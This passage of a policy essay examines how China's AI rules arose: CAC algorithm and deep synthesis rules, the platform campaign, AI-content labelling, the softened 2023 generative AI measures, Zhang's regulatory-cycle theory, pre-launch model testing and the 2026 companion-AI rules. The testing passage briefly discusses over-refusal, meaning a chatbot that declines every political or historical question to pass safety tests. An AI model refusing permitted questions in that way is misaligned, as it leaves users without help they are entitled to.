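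However, the CAC's own draft barred platforms from using algorithms for "self-preferencing" and "improper competition". The final text drops the ban on self-preferencing and adds bans on monopoly conduct and on obstructing other companies' services. The CAC was therefore putting competition policy into its algorithm rules at the height of the campaign, before SAMR signed them. This suggests that the campaign influenced the rules through more than a bargain with one agency. In an earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) wrote that the authorities added the bans on anti-competitive practices and excessive price discrimination as they cracked down on platforms. Even the leading account of the rules' roots in content control thus attributes part of the text to the campaign.

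The delivery-worker clause has a more mixed history. In September 2020, two months before the campaign began, the magazine Renwu published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic. The two companies controlled 98% of a market with about six million couriers. Ele.me responded to intense public anger by letting customers offer to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden to customers.

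In July 2021 seven agencies led by SAMR and the CAC told delivery platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The CAC's draft in August included a clause on workers, and the final text added specific references to pay and rest. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry were the reason for the clause, which makes this his best-supported explanation for a provision outside the content rules. Their account explains where the idea came from, but it does not show that the CAC would have acted on it as readily if the leadership had not been pressing platforms to treat workers better that year.

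The clause had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. In its public filing, Meituan describes a system that makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. But the rules set no fine of their own for breaking this clause, and the police kept detaining couriers who organised strikes.

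Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, supplied the name of the second set of rules. Its research institute argued in May 2020 that "deepfake" was an unscientific word that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the term before. The CAC adopted it in the January 2022 draft, but explained in an accompanying article that the rules responded to the Party's call for action on deepfakes. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters. He suggests that Tencent's choice may have partly backfired, because the broader term came with broader rules that also covered ordinary generated text.

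The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, an expert also mentioned New York City's similar public directory of algorithms used by city agencies. But domestic precedents are enough to explain the idea of a registry, since Chinese ministries already kept registries of websites and the CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019.

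### What the campaign may still explain

People who emphasise the campaign can accept nearly all of this history and reply that content control explains why the CAC chose recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but not why it wrote binding rules in 2021, why those rules covered prices and wages, or why companies took them seriously. In DigiChina's collection, Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, described the August draft as part of a pattern of rules for large platforms over the previous year, which he attributed largely to a backlash against predatory business practices. A Chinese legal analysis translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, places the rules after the privacy law's article on automated decisions and a September 2021 policy document that gave regulators about three years to build a system for governing algorithms.

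The reply is strongest on the breadth of the rules, since the drafts show that competition and pricing clauses were added during the campaign. Its argument about timing is harder to judge. The pandemic slowed work on these topics in the first half of 2020, and the Party's outline gave the CAC a mandate that December, so rules in 2021 or 2022 would not have been surprising even without the campaign. The campaign may have brought them forward by some months.

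The three-week ban on Toutiao shows that the CAC could hurt a large platform in 2018 without any new law. Its power to fine was more limited. Creemers noted in the same collection that the August draft's maximum of 30,000 yuan was the most that ministries had been able to impose under their own rules since 1996. The final text raised the maximum, but large fines still had to be based on national laws, including those passed during the campaign.

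The campaign influenced the deep synthesis rules much less. SAMR did not sign them, and their main requirements concern false or politically harmful content, personal data and security. The CAC also finished them months after the leadership called for an end to the rectification. The view that China's AI rules grew from control of online content therefore fits these rules with few qualifications, though it does not fit every Chinese AI rule as well.

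### Labels and the penalties of 2026

The duty to label synthetic media can be used to test how the content rules developed after the campaign. It first appeared in the 2019 audiovisual rules, was included in both later sets of rules, and became a separate regulation in 2025. The CAC's notice issuing the regulation, translated as *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (China Internet Information Office, 2025), went to the CAC's local branches and to police, telecommunications and broadcasting authorities.

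*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in full from AGORA, cites the Cybersecurity Law and the CAC's three earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as its legal basis. It does not name either of the data laws passed during the campaign. In an explanation reposted by zgm.cn, a CAC official describes the measures as adding detail to existing labelling duties.

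Since 1 September 2025, AI services have had to put visible or audible labels on content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata recording who made it. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If they find none, they mark the content as possibly synthetic when the uploader declares it AI-made, and as suspected synthetic when they only detect signs of AI. A user may ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label, but the service must first explain the user's duties and then keep records for at least six months. Companies must also submit their labelling arrangements when they file an algorithm with the registry.

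The measures contain no fines and refer regulators to other laws and rules. The CAC announced its first penalties against apps under the measures on 25 November 2025. These were warnings, rectification orders and removals from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. In February 2026 the CAC reported action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

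In April 2026, eight years after the ban on ByteDance's Toutiao, the CAC found that the company's apps Jianying and Maoxiang and its website Jimeng AI had not labelled AI content properly. Reuters reported, without giving details, that the authorities had issued warnings and penalised those responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests a fine on the scale of Didi's.

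In May 2026, the CAC also began requiring labels on staged short videos, which have nothing to do with AI. Platforms removed about 241,000 videos in roughly two months, according to *短视频内容标注不规范* (崔, 2026) in Science and Technology Daily. Some of the punished accounts had posted invented scenes of suffering delivery couriers. By requiring labels on acted scenes as well as synthetic ones, the CAC is treating AI as one more source of misleading content.

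A larger drive against AI misuse supports the same conclusion. By 2 September 2026 the CAC had counted more than 5.61 million items removed, 49,000 accounts punished and 2,400 websites and apps dealt with. These totals cover far more than missing labels. The CAC's notice, reprinted in 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), gives examples ranging from fake disaster footage and impersonated celebrities to AI parodies of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*. It also reports stricter checks on training text for chatbots including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. None of the examples concerns prices, wages or competition, but a drive aimed at content would be unlikely to find such cases.

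Two weeks later the CAC published another set of cases, in which it grouped AI labelling with data breaches and weak passwords. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) highlights a property company in Chongqing that had collected more than 5,000 records of customers' faces for marketing without their separate consent. The local regulator fined the company under the Personal Information Protection Law and other rules. The CAC now enforces its content rules alongside the campaign's privacy law, which it relies on when a complaint is about someone's data.

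## The case that the campaign's cost taught Beijing to go easier on AI

The CAC's warnings to ByteDance in 2026 over unlabelled AI content were mild compared with the 8 billion yuan fine it imposed on Didi in 2022. The offences differ, but some observers think Beijing decided to treat AI companies more gently because the campaign had scared off so much investment. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who has studied the campaign's abrupt timing, has a theory of why Beijing would ease off and why the change might not last.

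### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang calls her theory the "dynamic pyramid" in *High Wire*, her 2024 book on how China regulates its technology companies. The top leadership sits at the peak, regulators in the middle, and companies and the public at the base. As Zhang explains in *Agility Over Stability*, the leaders have great power but little time or specialist knowledge, so they leave most decisions to regulators. Regulators answer to the people above them and avoid anything that might look like resistance to current policy. From 2015 that policy was "Internet Plus", a plan to modernise the economy with digital technology, so regulators went easy on platforms.

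China's leaders tend not to find out about a problem until it threatens financial or social stability. Regulators compete with one another for authority and have little reason to report trouble in an industry that the leadership favours. Companies also lobby the leadership directly. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, first proposed the Internet Plus policy, and some companies have members of political families as investors. Censorship limits public complaints.

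Once top leaders signal alarm, every agency wants to prove its loyalty and expand its authority. Courts rarely restrain the agencies, and companies seldom resist. Alibaba, for example, thanked its regulator after the record fine. Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that switches only between two extremes, as a simple thermostat turns a heater fully on or off.

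The harsh phase then damages confidence, and regulators back off. Zhang told The Wire China in 2024 that regulators had become wary "because of the painful memory of the previous cycle". She cited the draft video game rules of December 2023, which caused a severe market reaction even though lawyers had already seen earlier drafts. She said AI was "at the very beginning of the cycle", when regulators do too little.

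The theory is less clear about what happens after confidence collapses. Yukyung Yeo, reviewing *High Wire* in Pacific Affairs, summarises the last step differently, saying that the state uses the loss of confidence to justify further intervention. If weak confidence can lead to either restraint or more intervention, the theory explains past swings better than it forecasts the next one.

### What the campaign cost

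By the best-known estimate of the damage, China's big technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value between 2020 and 2022. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* cites Reuters for the figure. It measures investors' paper losses, which are a poor measure of harm to the economy. Regulators may even have wanted some of the loss. If Alibaba can no longer keep merchants off rival sites, its shareholders lose while merchants and competitors gain. Share prices also reflected zero-COVID restrictions, trouble in the property market and a US law requiring tougher audits of Chinese companies listed there.

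The evidence on hiring is narrower but more persuasive. In the DigiChina forum of early 2023, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group reported that hiring growth at leading platforms, from ride-hailing and online shopping to games and social media, was down 50% in December 2021 from a year earlier. The figure was based on data from Maimai, a Chinese professional networking site. A global slump cannot explain the fall, because technology companies elsewhere were hiring rapidly at the time. China's economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The long Shanghai lockdown and the main US controls on chip exports cannot explain the fall either, because both came in 2022.

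This is still a figure for one month, and data from a networking site cover office staff better than couriers or drivers. The wording is also somewhat unclear about whether hiring halved or only its growth rate did. Further falls in 2022 are much harder to attribute to the campaign, because lockdowns and a weak economy affected the same companies. The hiring data and the market losses don't isolate the campaign's effect, because neither compares companies that regulators targeted with similar ones they left alone.

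Creemers points out that venture investment in Chinese technology hit a record in 2021, but the campaign could still have been costly, because money can leave consumer apps while more flows into chips and robotics. Zhang told Project Syndicate, in *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, that the campaign had cut investment in consumer technology and helped the state steer capital towards "hard tech". If so, the cost fell mainly on an industry that Beijing valued less than AI. Officials could have concluded that they should protect strategic technologies without concluding that the campaign was a mistake.

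### From the April draft to the July measures

Zhang's main evidence of leniency is how the generative AI measures changed in 2023. The CAC published a draft on 11 April, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text in July. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and AGORA carries a translation of the final version.

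| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | "Effective measures" to improve the same qualities |
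| Retraining after bad output | Within three months | No deadline |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch | Services able to influence opinion or mobilise people; no stated timing |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC and six others |

The change on accuracy matters most. Chatbots produce text by predicting likely words and sometimes state falsehoods, so no company could have promised that every answer would be true. The final text instead requires a company to show that it made an effort to be accurate. Dropping the three-month deadline also removed the potentially large expense of retraining a big model.

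Other changes helped companies less than they seem to. A fine of 100,000 yuan would have mattered little to Baidu or Alibaba, and the heavier penalties in national laws still apply. The draft's Chinese wording on scope can also be read as covering only development that leads to a public service. If so, the final text clarified the rule more than it relaxed it. Some clauses became stricter. Companies must now report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, and the CAC can have other agencies block foreign AI services that break the rules.

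Zhang argues that the leniency was deliberate. She draws on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that laws influence people partly by showing them what others want and helping them coordinate, apart from any punishment. In her reading, the measures mostly repeat existing duties and give the public little new protection, and their value lies in showing investors, officials and judges that the leadership wants AI to grow. The signal was credible because several ministries with different interests had to agree on the text. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, signed second, after the CAC.

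Early enforcement supported Zhang's view. Within two weeks of the measures taking effect, regulators had approved services from 11 companies. Zhang said in spring 2024 that regulators had not investigated any company under the measures for misusing data or infringing copyright.

### A lesson, or pressure from elsewhere?

The April draft is hard to explain if the campaign taught the CAC restraint. The agency published it a year after the Politburo called for an end to the rectification, when the damage to confidence was already plain. The draft was softened over the next three months, after others objected. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

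The Carnegie paper has its own theory of cycles, in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when both are weak. In 2021 growth was high and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. By early 2023 ChatGPT had shown that China was behind in language models, US export controls threatened its supply of advanced chips, and the economy had grown about 3% in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, the month before the final measures appeared. Under this theory, Beijing would have softened the rules even if it had never acted against Ant or Alibaba.

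There are also some signs that Beijing learned a lesson from the campaign. In January 2023 a professor invited to address the national legislature argued that stifling platforms holds back the digital economy. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that the invitation suggested doubts about whether the campaign had been a good idea. The planning agency also began to promote reviews of how new regulations would affect the economy, and business sentiment in particular. Officials would have had less reason to want such reviews if they thought the campaign had done no harm.

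The explanations also overlap. Zhang lists the campaign alongside Covid policy and intervention in the property market as reasons confidence was so low in 2023, so the campaign itself caused part of the "weak economy". Still, ChatGPT and the chip controls better explain why Beijing made an exception for AI and why the CAC's draft changed so quickly. The campaign's cost probably made ministries more receptive to the companies' objections, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for the softer text.

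### Testing before launch

The CAC's practice became stricter even as the text of the measures softened. The final version no longer required companies to pass a security assessment before launch, but regulators still made them wait to launch. In the summer of 2023 Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, according to press reports that Zhang cites.

Analysts have disagreed about whether to call the system registration or licensing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, contrasts two scholars' accounts. Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan found that regulators were treating registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

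Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024, and their accounts support Sheehan's view. They described two parallel filings. The first is the ordinary entry in the algorithm registry, which is largely a formality. For most chatbots and image generators open to the public, the CAC then requires a second filing for large models. The company submits its internal test results, its rules for labelling training data and a list of blocked keywords. It also gives the provincial CAC office accounts for testing the model. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but this can go on for a long time. The lawyers contradicted one another on details such as who starts the process, but all agreed that content, political and otherwise, was the main concern.

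The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. Under it, at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. This applies to raw output, before any filter removes unsuitable answers. Companies must not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or designed to elicit illegal content, and must answer all others.

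Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that sells help with these filings, gives further thresholds:

- testers put 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 900 answers must be acceptable;
- they also ask 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them;
- of 4,000 training items that people check by hand, 96% must pass, and an automated check of a tenth of the data must reach 98%.

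Another set of questions tests whether the model refuses too much. This is sensible, since a chatbot that declined every political or historical question would pass the safety tests but be of little use. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing has little choice but to follow it. Companies do have some say in the tests they must pass, since Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought China close to the American leaders in early 2025, all helped to draft the standard.

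The number of services that clear the filing process has risen quickly. The Carnegie paper counts 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) adds 446 for 2025, for a total of 748. Apps that build on a model already on file can use a simpler local registration. The increase shows that the filing requirement is not stifling the industry, but it cannot show how strict the tests are, because the CAC does not publish how many companies are still waiting or have given up.

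Beijing has therefore been lenient about research, copyright and business use, and strict about what a public chatbot may say. Zhang calls this approach "bifurcated". The split limits what the campaign's cost can explain, because the CAC kept its tightest controls on online content, which it had cared about long before Ant's listing. Those controls have eased slightly, but the Carnegie paper suggests a reason unrelated to economics: a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

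### New rules and investigations in 2026

In April 2026 China issued rules, effective 15 July, for AI services that imitate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction", such as AI companions. *Are we human?* (Wency Chen, 2026) reports that the rules cite dependence, harm to mental health, privacy leaks and extremist ideas as risks. Customer service bots, workplace assistants and tools for education or research are exempt unless they also involve such interaction.

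In early July, before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba told users that they would withdraw custom agents from Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's largest chatbots. Users could give these agents a name, a character and a style of speech. Alibaba set 10 July as the end date for humanlike and user-made agents and 15 July for Qwen's broader agent functions. ByteDance also chose 15 July, though it cited only "product function adjustments". The rules had no record of enforcement, but they apparently led both companies to remove more than was required, since many of the agents were tutors or assistants of the kind that the rules exempt. The companies may have found it cheaper to drop the whole feature than to work out which agents counted as companions.

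Regulators had already taken a harder tone towards platforms in general. In *'Not a crackdown'*, Frank Chen (2026) described agencies summoning companies, opening prominent investigations and publicly naming offenders after several years of keeping a low profile. Regulators made at least four announcements on a single day in June. "It's not a crackdown," said Zhu Tian, an economist at a Shanghai business school, though he found the worry understandable given memories of 2021. Other observers thought the aim was to defend market order, including by curbing monopolies and price wars. The Trip.com penalty followed in July.

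The sequence of harsh enforcement, easing and renewed pressure on platforms broadly matches Zhang's cycle, but the latest turn is milder than the first. SAMR took about six months over its Trip.com case and based it on a law that companies had known for years. This is closer to the "normalised supervision" that the Politburo promised in 2022, and Zhu's description seems right so far.

AI fits the cycle less well. Zhang's forecast that regulators would avoid very aggressive action against the big AI companies has held up. Her model also implies that they will wait until a problem has become serious, but the CAC has added rules every year or two, each for a fairly specific problem. Yeo doubted that an agency so close to the Party and so strict about content would ever become a cautious regulator of AI, and the steady flow of rules supports that doubt.

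A comprehensive AI law would be a clearer sign of where policy is heading. According to the Carnegie paper, China delayed plans for one during the pro-growth turn after 2022 and chose to build on existing rules. In 2025 the leadership promised to speed up work on AI laws and regulations, but that year's main change to national law was the single article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, which carries no penalty. The generative AI measures and the humanlike AI rules are both officially "interim". Zhang points out that interim measures commit the government to little, so the CAC and its partner ministries could tighten them without waiting for the legislature. She expects them to do so abruptly if lax rules lead to a serious accident. No AI failure has yet alarmed the leadership the way Ant's lending did, so this part of her theory remains untested.
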